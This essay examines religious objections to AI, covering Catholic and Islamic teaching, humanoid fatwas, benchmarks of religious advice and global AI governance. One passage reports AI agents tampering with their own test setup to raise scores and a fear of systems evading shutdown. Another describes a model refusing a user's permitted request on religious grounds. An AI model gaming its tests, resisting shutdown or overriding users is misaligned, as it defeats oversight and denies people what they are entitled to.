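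The encyclical contains very little about language models or robots, as readers told The Catholic Register, a Canadian newspaper. Umbrello, one of the people it interviewed, thinks Leo is asking who benefits from each AI system and who gets left behind. The old man's carer does well by that test because he is frail and it helps him. A hospital that gave rich patients human nurses and poor patients robots would do badly, even if the robots never made a mistake. Leo's concern for dignity thus leads to a fairness argument, though he would presumably still object to treating people as units of output even if everyone were treated that way.

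Some Western philosophers defend a special human worth without appealing to God. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, welcomes the encyclical but argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. He describes a crowd cheering a robot that won a half-marathon in Beijing without sweating or showing pride or exhaustion in its face. The example suggests why a person might value a slower human runner more, but it does not show that anyone did wrong by building the robot.

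### Muslim responses to Leo

Muslims have responded to the encyclical in several places. *The Honored Children of Adam* (Akhtar, 2026), a Muslim reading of the encyclical, takes its title from the Quranic verse on which Muslims base *karama*, or dignity. In *Islam e l'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("Islam and Artificial Intelligence"), an article for the news site Middle East Eye, Hesham Gaafar compares Leo's teaching with Islamic thought in detail.

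Gaafar finds that Catholics and Muslims agree on two main points: nobody may reduce a person to data, productivity or usefulness, and nobody can hand moral responsibility to a machine. Catholics base these views on creation in God's image, and Muslims on the honour God gave Adam's descendants, human stewardship of the earth, and the trust that humanity accepted. Gaafar adds an argument from *tawhid*, the oneness of God. If only God is absolute, then no market or algorithm is destiny, and people should not surrender their judgement to one as if it were an idol.

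A writer for Amaliah, a media company for Muslim women, applies the same idea to the claim that AI is inevitable, which she calls "the sales pitch of technocrats" and not God's decree. Her complaint began when the organisers of an event she was involved in used an AI-made poster as though this were now normal practice.

Gaafar thinks Catholic criticism of economic power is more developed than Muslim criticism. Leo warns that private companies with more resources than many states now control AI. Gaafar thinks Muslims debating AI spend too much time on whether a particular use is *halal* (permitted) or *haram* (forbidden), and too little on whether the AI economy is just. He points to the people who label data and screen violent material for AI companies, many of them young, badly paid and in poorer countries. He argues that Islamic law can address this question, because Muhammad taught that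 people share certain essential resources, and jurists could extend that principle to data and computing infrastructure.

This would change how one judges the old man's carer. If workers in another country suffered psychological harm while training it, the machine is not fair merely because it understands every accent. But Gaafar is too quick to treat the older questions as insufficient. A Muslim engineer deciding whether to take a job at a humanoid factory may not learn from a theory of economic justice whether making the figures is a sin.

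The agreement with Leo also does not extend to the human form. Catholics put statues in their churches, so a Catholic could build the carer without worrying about its human likeness, while a follower of the Dar al-Mustafa fatwa could not. Other Muslims are more concerned with showing that Islam welcomes technology. The Arab News opinion article *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate* urges Leo to look to an Islamic tradition that sees no conflict between faith and scientific innovation, and recalls the scholars of Baghdad and Samarkand.

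### Extinction and fairness in religious language

Religious writers also use the arguments that dominate secular debate. *Humility or Hubris* (2026), an editorial in the Canadian Muslim Journal, reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning to a Toronto audience that, for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10 per cent if development continues unchecked. The editorial supports his call for global limits on superintelligence, systems that would outthink people in every area.

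The editorial adds religious objections that do not depend on Hinton's estimate. Its writer compares enthusiasts who promise that superintelligence will defeat death to Satan, who offered Adam the Tree of Immortality. The writer also argues that judging human worth by computing speed repeats the mistake of Iblis, who told God that he was better than Adam. These objections would remain even if engineers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never harm anyone, because they are about what people worship and what they think a human being is worth.

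In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, Ahmed Khater draws a similar distinction from Islamic jurisprudence. He supports AI that improves human life but opposes the aim of creating a posthuman species. He could reject a project with that aim even if it were carried out carefully and killed nobody.

Both of these Muslim responses come from North America, so they do not show what Muslims in Cairo or Jakarta think. Kirill's warnings about AI and the apocalypse are better evidence that religious leaders outside the West talk about catastrophe, though he means the end of the world foretold in scripture, not quite an engineering disaster. Concern about harm is widespread too. Yaqeen Institute's *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* argues that an American law shielding internet platforms from liability for what their users post let companies pursue growth with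 little attention to harm.

### Is extinction a rich country's worry?

Critics say that talk of extinction reflects the concerns of wealthy people in wealthy countries. A woman in Nairobi who watches violent videos all day at work so that an AI company can filter them out may already have nightmares and be unable to pay for treatment. If researchers and officials spend most of their time on a disaster that may never happen, they have less time for her. The people who choose conference topics usually have safe jobs, and some work for the companies that harm her.

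Younas makes a cultural version of this criticism, arguing that many traditions do not imagine a powerful new being as an enemy that will replace humanity. In Islamic accounts of the last days, the Mahdi, a rightly guided leader, and the Dajjal, a deceiver, both appear within a plan that God controls. Confucians ask how to bring power into an ethical order. Younas also observes that dinosaurs appeared and disappeared without a "moral apocalypse".

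Younas's examples are weaker than his general point. Many Muslims pray for protection from the Dajjal, and a well-known hadith describes him as the greatest trial since Adam. The dinosaurs died out, which is what people who worry about extinction want humans to avoid. Still, Younas is right that people can respond to a powerful machine by asking how to live with it as well as how to defeat it. He also grants that the concerns about danger have some merit.

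But extinction would kill the woman in Nairobi too. She has less say than an executive in San Francisco over whether to run the risk, and she will get a smaller share of the profits, so the gamble is more unfair to her. The origin of a warning also does not show that it is false. The danger is less speculative than it once was. The Canadian Muslim Journal mentions AI agents that tampered with their own testing setup in the summer of 2026 to raise their scores, and reports Christiano's fear that a far more capable system might get around a shutdown switch.

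This reply shows that she has a stake in preventing extinction, but not how likely extinction is or that preventing it should come before paying for her treatment. It is also less convincing when the danger is permanent loss of human control. If distant companies already make the decisions that shape her life, she may doubt that she has much control to lose. She could still lose more, because people can organise against a company or vote for a government that regulates it, but they may have no way to resist a system nobody can stop.

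Critics can also call the project of building humanlike machines parochial. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* describes AI as a danger to both Islam and humanity, and blames an old Christian idea. It relies on the historian David F. Noble, who argued that centuries of Christian belief shaped modern technology. On this view, the ambition to build such machines is particular to one culture, and people in other cultures have reason to fear them. Noble's history may explain why some Europeans had such high hopes for machines, but it cannot explain why companies in China now make most of the humanoids.

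### Disgust and custom

A sceptic may say that act-based objectors are only reacting from disgust or habit, and justify the reaction in religious terms afterwards. Some evidence supports this. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 360 people in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong, and their feelings about an act predicted this judgement better than their beliefs about whether it did harm.

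The experiment also creates a problem for the sceptic. The view that an act is wrong only if it harms somebody was most common among students at elite universities, so it could be a custom too. People also usually feel something when they see cruelty or cheating. If strong feeling discredited a moral judgement, it would also discredit the judgement that cruelty and cheating are wrong.

The jurists' rulings may be mistaken, but they come from reasoning about texts and purposes. Disgust would lead people to condemn the machines that unsettle them most, which in the surveys by Castelo and Sarvary were androids that looked almost human. Yet Weltch reads the law as forbidding the building of a cheerful humanoid with a smooth visor, which few people would find creepy. Most scholars accept a human figure without a head, which many people would find much worse. A jurist may even forbid the making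 of a robot and then let the family keep it for cleaning. A person who was merely disgusted would be unlikely to arrive at these rulings.

Many of these objections do depend on custom, so that charge needs a different answer. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead fathers, what would persuade them to burn the bodies as the Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus took this to show the power of custom. But both peoples thought they owed their fathers honour, and their customs determined how to give it.

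The custom that a son sits at his dying father's bedside may work in the same way. One family would take leaving a dying man with a machine as a sign that he no longer matters. In another, the children may show their love by finding their father the best possible care and staying out of the nurses' way. This defence gives people who share the custom a serious objection, but little ground for condemning a family that does not share it.

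Some objections are only disgust. If the old man's neighbour shudders whenever the machine carer opens the door, but cannot name any duty it breaks or anyone it wrongs, a softer face or a few weeks' acquaintance may be enough to overcome his objection. The son would still have to justify visiting only on Sundays, because that objection concerns his duty to his father, not how the carer looks.

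## Whether these objections should change what AI systems are trained to do

The company that makes the widower's carer could change much of the carer's behaviour by retraining its software. It could teach the carer to mention prayer when he is grieving or to stop calling itself his friend, but retraining would not make his son visit on Wednesdays.

An alignment target is the set of values, instructions or rules that developers train an AI system to follow. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then adjust it by rewarding answers that people or other AI programs rate highly, or that fit a written description of good behaviour. Religious objectors might want to change a model's answers about religion, how humanlike its persona is (its name, manner and claims about itself), or whether anyone builds it at all.

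Training can change what a model says, including the errors about Sikh verses that the SGPC complained about. Developers can also change a persona, for instance by training a model to explain Krishna's teaching without speaking as Krishna.

Changing how a machine is trained cannot answer an objection to building it. The Dar al-Mustafa fatwa forbids building a complete humanoid, however the machine is trained to behave. Hughes similarly worries about building a machine that craves and suffers. Training such a machine never to complain would only hide its suffering.

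Even a machine's persona depends only partly on training. Designers choose its face and voice, and one company can put another company's plain-spoken model inside a lifelike android.

### What the laboratories have written down

The large AI laboratories publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. It sets default behaviour on many subjects, including personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a "constitution" in training. This was a list of separate principles until January 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with a document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. A principle in the old list might tell the model to choose the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026).

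In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) found almost no mention of religion in Anthropic's constitution or the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and mentions a new default about following relevant social norms. That default might stop a model from joking about someone's Ramadan fast, but a social norm is weaker than a religious prohibition.

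Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules from its new Model Spec and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". Since "assistant" usually refers to a person and "GPT" is a product name, someone who dislikes treating programs as people might welcome the change. But few users read the document, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

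OpenAI lets developers shape applications within its limits, and lets users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A monastery could therefore build a dry reference tool on the same model that a company uses for a chatty companion.

Anthropic's decision to explain its reasons could make some religious objections harder to include in a general document for training models. A trainer can give reasons that almost anyone accepts for not deceiving a lonely man, but it is harder to give such reasons for a ban that rests on a hadith. The most the document could easily add is that many users accept such a ban, and that a model should take this into account when it talks to them.

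### How often models mention religion

Wingate and colleagues built a test called AllFaith to measure how often models bring up religion when nobody has asked about it. They collected 343 questions, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as grief, marriage and forgiveness. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they expected an answer to each question to refer to religion, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average rating was about 3, or "maybe".

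The researchers then tested 27 models on 150 of the questions. An AI judge gave full credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious leader or a religious practice, even meditation. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

This figure exaggerates the general gap, because the researchers kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The AI judge may also have missed some mentions of religion, because one sample answer that scored zero advised the user to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper is inconsistent about where the gap is widest. According to its abstract, models mention religion less in personal matters such as grief than in abstract questions, but in its results section, grief is among the subjects with higher scores.

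The survey also asked people to imagine the questions coming up "in conversation between two ordinary people", rather than with a machine. A woman might expect her sister to offer to pray for her and be disturbed if a chatbot did the same. For someone who objects to simulated presence, a program that talks about God like a friend from church could be worse than one that never mentions Him. The survey shows that many Americans connect these questions with religion, but it doesn't show that they want a machine to bring religion up.

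In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) tested whether AI programs give Muslims good advice. They took their standard from a hadith that compares a good companion to a perfume-seller, whose scent rubs off on people, and a bad one to a man working a bellows, who may burn their clothes. They wrote 140 everyday dilemmas based on a thirteenth-century collection of Quranic verses and hadiths about virtue. In each conversation, a user described a problem and then pushed back on the answer, for example by flattering the program or misquoting a religious ruling. Two AI judges scored the replies from −1 for harmful company to +1 for the best.

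The researchers ran every dilemma three ways. In the first, the program had no information about the user's religion unless the dilemma revealed it. In the second, the user said they were a practising Muslim. In the third, the program also received a one-page guide to being a good companion. The table gives average scores after the user pushed back, for three general models and for Ansari, an assistant designed for Muslims.

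| System | Religion not stated | User says he or she is Muslim | With the one-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |

Most of the improvement in the general models came from adding information about who the user was, and none of it required new training. This suggests that the silence Wingate and colleagues measured often results from missing information about the user, and that a setting or a sentence of introduction could correct much of it.

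The scores should be treated with some caution because the two judges gave the same score only 66 per cent of the time, and no panel of Muslim scholars had yet reviewed the dilemmas. The test is also based on the assumption that a program may be a companion at all. Qiu and Cheng think calling a machine a companion is a misuse of the word, so to them a higher score might mean a more convincing imitation.

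Kadous and Olsen found that the programs gave in most often when users insisted or made a personal appeal, such as "if you cared about me you'd help". That appeal makes sense only to someone who treats the program as a being that could care. A less humanlike persona might attract fewer such appeals, though Kadous and Olsen did not test this.

### When a model does not know the law

Telling a model about its user cannot give it knowledge it lacks. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models available in 2025 on 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts, covering four Sunni and three Shia schools of Islamic law. The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65 per cent correctly and gave wrong or invented content in 21.25 per cent of cases. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two models by more than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that developers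 need to train models on many more Islamic legal texts.

Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa set for a sale in which the buyer pays now and receives the goods later. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted such false premises more than 40 per cent of the time.

Newer models may do better. In the tests by Kadous and Olsen, several stronger models improved their answers when a user misquoted a ruling, apparently because the misquotation prompted them to check it. But a mistake about religious law can do serious harm, as with the woman who asks whether her divorce is valid. The case for changing what developers train models on is strong here, and it does not depend on accepting any objection to humanlike machines, because Muslims who welcome chatbots also want them to represent Abu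 Hanifa's views accurately.

### Principles that people with different beliefs could accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, made an influential case for taking many moral traditions into account in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers need fair principles that people with different beliefs can accept on reflection, because otherwise a powerful technology would impose some people's values on everyone else. In his view, developers do not need to discover the one true morality, which people would keep disputing anyway.

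Gabriel suggested three ways to look for such principles. Developers could identify values that different traditions already share, perhaps human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, a test from the philosopher John Rawls. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure.

Looking for shared values works well for a rule that a program must say it is a machine. Lukyanov wanted a law requiring this. Metz could support it because people cannot share a life on hidden terms, and Qiu and Cheng could support it because sincerity rules out self-deception. A secular consumer group would probably support it too. Their reasons would differ, but the developer only needs them to agree on the rule.

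The same method filters out what is distinctive about a tradition. Hardly anyone outside Islam thinks making a figure of a living creature is a sin, so the ban on figures would never become a shared principle. A Muslim who asked for the ban would get only the parts of his morality that other people already shared.

Rawls's test protects minorities more. A woman who did not know which religion she would belong to might accept the small nuisance of changing a setting if it protected her from having to use something her religion forbade. She would be less likely to accept a total ban on humanlike personas, since she might be a bedridden Christian who enjoys talking to one.

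Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from a perspective the user chooses. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

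If a Muslim engineer asked whether he may build a humanoid, an Overton model would describe both the Dar al-Mustafa fatwa and al-Bura'i's argument for permission, while a steerable model could answer as a follower of the Shafi'i school would. Both approaches are useful for questions about religion, but persona calls for steering, because the user experiences a persona directly and a program cannot be both plain and humanlike in the same reply. A distributional approach would be worse. If a fifth of the population objected to humanlike personas, it would give a plain one to every fifth user, most of whom would not be the people who objected.

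### Who speaks for a tradition

A developer who wanted to follow "the Islamic view" of humanoids would have to choose between jurists, as the disagreements at Doha showed. Existing models may already favour one school without anyone having intended it. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about Islam and included a task to detect such leanings. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o answered 56 per cent of questions correctly for the Hanafi school but only 37 per cent for the Maliki school.

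Kadous and Olsen reduced this problem by using a book that Muslims of different schools respect and by avoiding current disputes. That is sensible for a test of everyday virtue, but the method could not settle whether humanoids are permissible, because that question is still disputed.

Believers also disagree with their clergy. In one dilemma, a woman who has said she is a practising Muslim has booked hair extensions for a wedding, although the collection's hadiths forbid extensions. She asks the model to leave religion out of it and tell her which pieces look most natural. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and received the top score, while Qwen3-235B gave her instructions and received the lowest. A reminder would have been helpful if she had forgotten the ruling, but if she knew it and had made up her mind, Claude treated her faith as a reason to ignore her request. A developer who trained a model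 to do well on this test would be siding with the jurists against her.

People outside a tradition have an even stronger complaint if its rules are applied to them. Some jurists forbid drawing a person even without facial features, but one of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed was pleased that AI could make an image of a god for meditation. A model trained to follow the jurists' rule for all users would deprive him of a religious practice. If every tradition had a veto, a model might produce little about religion, which would satisfy neither him nor the jurists.

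These difficulties are a reason not to make any tradition's rulings binding on everyone, but AI developers can still ask religious people what they want. A model that users can steer does not have to adopt a single Islamic view, because each user can choose whether to name a school of Islamic thought.

### Why an average cannot settle it

Gabriel's suggestion of combining people's views sounds like the most democratic option, and developers might try it with ratings. Suppose 80 per cent of people like a humanlike persona and rate it +3. The other 20 per cent hold it forbidden. They have not said how many points they dislike it by, so someone has to choose a number for them. At −10, the average is

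0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4,

and the developer builds the persona. At −13, it is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−13) = 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2,

and the developer does not. The result changes at −12. Nobody's opinion has changed between the two sums, and no fact about the objectors makes −13 more accurate than −10.

A fixed scale doesn't remove the problem. If −5 is the lowest rating allowed, the average is +1.4 and the objectors lose however serious the offence is to them. Without a limit, they can win by choosing a low enough number. A group that made up 1 per cent of the population would need to choose a number below −297, which is more extreme than −13 but no more arbitrary.

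People can want what they consider forbidden, so a prohibition is not just a strong dislike. A Muslim keeping the Ramadan fast may badly want lunch and still refuse it. Someone who considers a humanlike persona forbidden might likewise find it charming. Adding up ratings treats a duty as one more preference, so Metz's argument against machines that maximise utility applies here too.

Developers often ask raters only which of two answers they prefer. This avoids choosing a number for the objectors, but it does so by ignoring how strongly they object. In a standard method, the computer gives each answer a score so that the difference between the scores, *d*, predicts the share of raters who prefer one to the other:

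share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

If 80 per cent prefer the humanlike answer, *d* is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. *d* would be the same if the remaining 20 per cent only slightly preferred the plain answer. Training then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer for every user, including the 20 per cent. This is one way ordinary training can reduce the variety of answers, a danger Sorensen and colleagues have also raised.

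### A ban or a default

A developer could instead forbid humanlike personas regardless of the ratings, or make the model plain by default and let users change that setting. The table compares these two policies with averaging.

| Objection | Average of ratings | Ban on humanlike personas | Plain default that users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user does not want to talk to a humanlike program | Met only if enough other people object | Met | Met |
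| Hindus object to a program that speaks as Krishna | Met only if enough other people object | Met | Not met if someone else switches the persona on |
| Qiu and Cheng fear that users of companion programs deceive themselves | Met only if enough other people object | Mostly met | Met only for users who keep the default |
| Some Muslim jurists forbid building complete humanoids | Not met | Not met | Not met |
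| A son should sit with his dying father himself | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A ban satisfies the most objections, but it makes the 80 per cent give up something they like for a reason most of them do not accept. A narrower ban would be easier to defend. A developer could stop programs from giving personal advice in the voice of a god or a Guru, but still let a teacher in Varanasi use them to write Krishna's lines for a school play. The Akal Takht would still object if the school filmed a similar play about a Guru.

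A default that users can change protects people who object to using a humanlike persona themselves, but it does less for people who think nobody should use one. It may also fail the users Friedman and Kirill worry about most, because a lonely man has more reason than anyone to switch the friendly persona on.

Making the humanlike persona the default would require only 20 per cent of users to change the setting, but objectors would encounter something they consider forbidden before they could turn it off. If the persona were off by default, users who like it would lose only the few seconds needed to turn it on. Asking every new user to choose would be fairer than either default, and for ordinary warmth and small talk this seems the best available policy. It lets the minority keep its rule without imposing it on others, and nobody has to weigh a sin against other users' preferences.

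### From a principle to a design

After a company accepts a religious principle, its engineers still have to work out what it requires. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) studied this step using Catholic social teaching, which is Western but bears directly on AI persona. They interviewed eight theologians who specialise in this teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. They gave each person a handout explaining six principles, such as human dignity and solidarity, and a list of possible designs for social media and AI models. For each principle, participants chose the designs they thought would put it into practice and explained why.

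One of the designs was "anti-anthropomorphic AI", which avoids making the program seem human. All eight theologians and five of the engineers chose it for human dignity. Six theologians but only one engineer chose it for solidarity. One theologian explained that treating AI like a person "indirectly undermines solidarity between actual human persons", because it encourages people to think of themselves as machines. That connection was not in the handout, and most of the engineers did not make it on their own.

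The two groups agreed on most other points, so a short explanation may help an engineer a great deal. But with eight people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences. The researchers had also taken their designs from earlier work on Catholic teaching, which made a match more likely. They recruited a historian of Catholic teaching by mistake, and she thought that almost none of the designs followed from the principles. She explained that historians try to keep to what a text originally meant, whereas theologians apply it to new cases. Two companies that each asked one expert could therefore get very different answers, even if both experts knew the tradition well. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have begun meeting faith leaders.

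Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, trained a health assistant on principles he drew from Hindu texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*. He used a small version of Meta's Llama model and about 6,000 invented medical questions. An AI judge scored the assistant's answers for *ahimsa* (non-harm), *dharma* (duty) and helpfulness, and the training program averaged the scores with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If an answer strayed badly outside medicine, the program reduced its reward to zero regardless of its scores.

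On 100 difficult medical cases, the best trained version scored 70.9 per cent higher than the original model on *dharma* and 5.2 per cent higher on *ahimsa*. Its helpfulness score was 7.4 per cent lower than the original's when rated by a judge not used in training, but higher when rated by the judge used in training.

These numbers show that developers can train a model to follow rules with Hindu names, but the rules are less distinctive than the names. Madan defined *dharma* as staying within the assistant's assigned subject, and his program checked this partly with lists of keywords. This definition has some basis in the *Gita*, where Krishna says it is better to do one's own duty badly than another person's well. But Krishna is urging a reluctant warrior to fight his own relatives, and that duty involves more than declining off-topic requests, such as those for financial advice. A hospital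 with no interest in Hinduism would want the same behaviour from its chatbot as a matter of professional limits.

The project also concerns only what the program says. Raising a chatbot's *dharma* score would not address the objection of the Bangladeshi man who thought that meeting a god should take years of discipline.

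## Whether global AI rules need these traditions to be legitimate

A law or treaty binds even people who disagree with it, whereas a chatbot can treat each user differently. Legitimacy gives people who disagree with a rule a reason to accept it anyway. For example, a candidate who loses a fair election can have reason to accept the result even if she thinks the voters were foolish. She would not have that reason if her opponent had counted the votes alone.

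No world parliament makes rules about AI, so it is less clear what would take the place of a fair election in making such rules legitimate. People who say global rules need the support of Muslims, Hindus or Confucians may have any of three tests in mind.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Governments usually appeal to consent to justify global rules. A treaty binds only the states that join it, which stops large countries from imposing rules on small ones. But a government can agree to something that most of its people, or a minority it persecutes, would reject.

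The test of fair participation requires that the people a rule affects have a real chance to influence it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a very high standard, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. In practice, people settle for open hearings and a chance to change the draft. Those affected don't have to get their way, but they must be able to raise their actual objection. If a Muslim jurist objects to a robot's humanlike body but may comment only on technical matters such as its battery, the jurist has not meaningfully taken part.

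Under the third test, a rule must rest on reasons that everyone it binds could accept. Suppose a hundred governments hold open hearings and then ban complete humanoids because making them imitates God's creation. A Buddhist engineer in one of those countries may have spoken at a hearing, and her government has consented, but she has been given no reason she could accept. A rule can also fail because too few people had a part in writing it. If lawyers from five companies privately drafted a requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines, it would fail in this way even though nearly everyone could accept the reason for it.

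### May a global rule rest on religious reasons?

The third test comes mainly from John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that when citizens use state power over one another on fundamental questions, they owe each other reasons that people of different beliefs could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. He later said that people may also argue from religion, provided they offer suitable public reasons in due course.

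Rawls first applied the idea to democracies, then extended it to relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that favours Islam in its own institutions but tolerates other religions and consults its people. He thought liberal countries should accept it as an equal. On this view, Kazanistan could draw on Islam in its own law on humanoids, but it would need other reasons to propose a global ban.

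The Protestant philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that many believers think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their religion. To follow public reason, they must set aside what they consider most important, while a secular person can usually say what she really thinks. A jurist who opposes humanoids because of a hadith could add that the machines confuse children, but that would not be his reason. The anthropologist Talal Asad made a deeper criticism, arguing that the secular has its own history and its own assumptions about what religion is, and is not simply what remains when people remove religion.

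Some religious thinkers want secular law. Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born scholar of Islamic law, argues that Muslims can obey God sincerely only if the state does not force them to, and that they should defend public policies with reasons that every citizen can assess. Other Muslims reply that rulers have a duty to prevent public wrongs.

Wolterstorff is right that public reason places a heavier burden on believers, but his alternative is hard to apply to the whole world. If a hadith could justify a ban that binds Buddhists, a Hindu teaching about cows could justify a ban on beef that binds Muslims. A believer who would reject the second has a reason to doubt the first. This is a reason not to base a binding global rule solely on religious reasons, but people can still raise them in the debate, where they may draw attention to a problem others had missed.

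Diplomats faced this problem when they drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Brazil wanted Article 1 to state that God made human beings in his own image. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, replied that his country had its own ideals, such as propriety, and that he had not asked the others to include them. The final text refers to dignity, reason and conscience, but not to God. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain said of the period's discussions that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

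That agreement is valuable, but it leaves many questions open. A Catholic, a Confucian and a Kantian can all sign a statement that AI must respect human dignity and still disagree about whether a robot may sit with a dying person.

### Is a secular rule neutral?

Suppose a treaty lets companies sell any humanoid that passes a safety test. The treaty rests on no religion, and a Muslim who thinks such machines are sinful can still refuse to build or buy one. A religious ban would prevent everyone from building or buying one. That difference makes the secular rule easier to justify to people of many beliefs.

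But the freedom to refuse may not protect objectors much. A town's only large employer may start making humanoids, or a hospital may replace its night nurses with them. As Hershock argues about phones, someone can reject a device and still have to live in a society arranged around it. Not watching videos of a false Krishna also doesn't help a Hindu who is offended that they exist.

The safety test also contains a moral assumption. Officials who ask only whether a machine injures people have already decided that an objection to the act itself is no ground for a ban. They may be right, but someone who believes that some harmless acts are wrong cannot see that decision as neutral.

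This does not make secular and religious rules equally partial, but it does suggest that a secular rule should include protections beyond a safety test, such as a right to deal with a human instead of a machine and protection for workers whose conscience forbids them to build humanlike machines.

### What governments have already agreed

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, came close to the first of these in its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. All 193 member states adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. They based it on the equal and inherent dignity of every human being, regardless of religion, and agreed that nobody should be treated as an object when interacting with AI, including when it cares for sick or old people.

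UNESCO's members also agreed that people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, and to refuse the machine and ask for a human. They called for research into how companion robots affect relationships between people. They also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, as many of the Doha jurists would. But a recommendation is not binding, so a patient cannot enforce this right to refuse a robot nurse unless her country has made it law.

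The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must protect human dignity and individual autonomy, and should seek to ensure that people are told, where appropriate, when they are dealing with AI. The convention's explanatory report warns against making AI seem human in a way that interferes with dignity, but does not specify when that happens. Countries outside Europe may join, and several took part in the negotiations, including Japan, Mexico and the United States. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, also took part. No other religion has a comparable place in diplomacy, which gives Catholics an advantage under the test of participation.

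The United Nations has not produced a comparable set of rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part, according to allAfrica (2026). Religious groups can attend as part of civil society, but a scientific panel is poorly suited to assessing their objections, because experiments cannot show whether making a human figure offends God, though they can test whether companion programs make people lonelier.

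Muslim leaders have asked for a larger role. The Muslim Council of Elders, a body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi, brought religious and technology leaders together in Geneva that same month, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The newspaper later reported that the council called in October for religious leaders to help shape global policy on AI and climate change.

### The Riyadh Charter

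Governments in the Islamic world have also written their own AI text, the Riyadh Charter. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) launched it with Saudi Arabia's AI authority in September 2024. All 53 member states approved it in March 2025, as Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a presentation of the project, gives three reasons for creating another charter: existing principles claim to be universal but ignore local cultures, are too abstract, and don't distinguish public from commercial uses of AI. ICESCO aimed instead for a "local universal", a set of principles that start from the Islamic world but make sense to everyone. This is a promising answer to the dispute over public reason because it lets people argue from their own tradition towards conclusions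 that others can share.

The resulting principles are mostly familiar. AI should respect dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity, and people should keep control of it and compensate those it harms. The more distinctive parts are an emphasis on the family and a list of virtues for developers and users, beginning with wisdom. ICESCO also proposes a principle of "truth and authenticity", which it explains in terms of knowledge and intellectual honesty rather than machines that pass for people. The presentation does not discuss *taswir*, or whether a robot may have a human body.

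The charter for Islamic countries leaves out the best-known Islamic objection to humanlike machines, perhaps because ICESCO's members disagreed about humanoids or thought the subject lay outside an organisation for education, science and culture. ICESCO complains about abstract principles, but much of its own list is abstract too.

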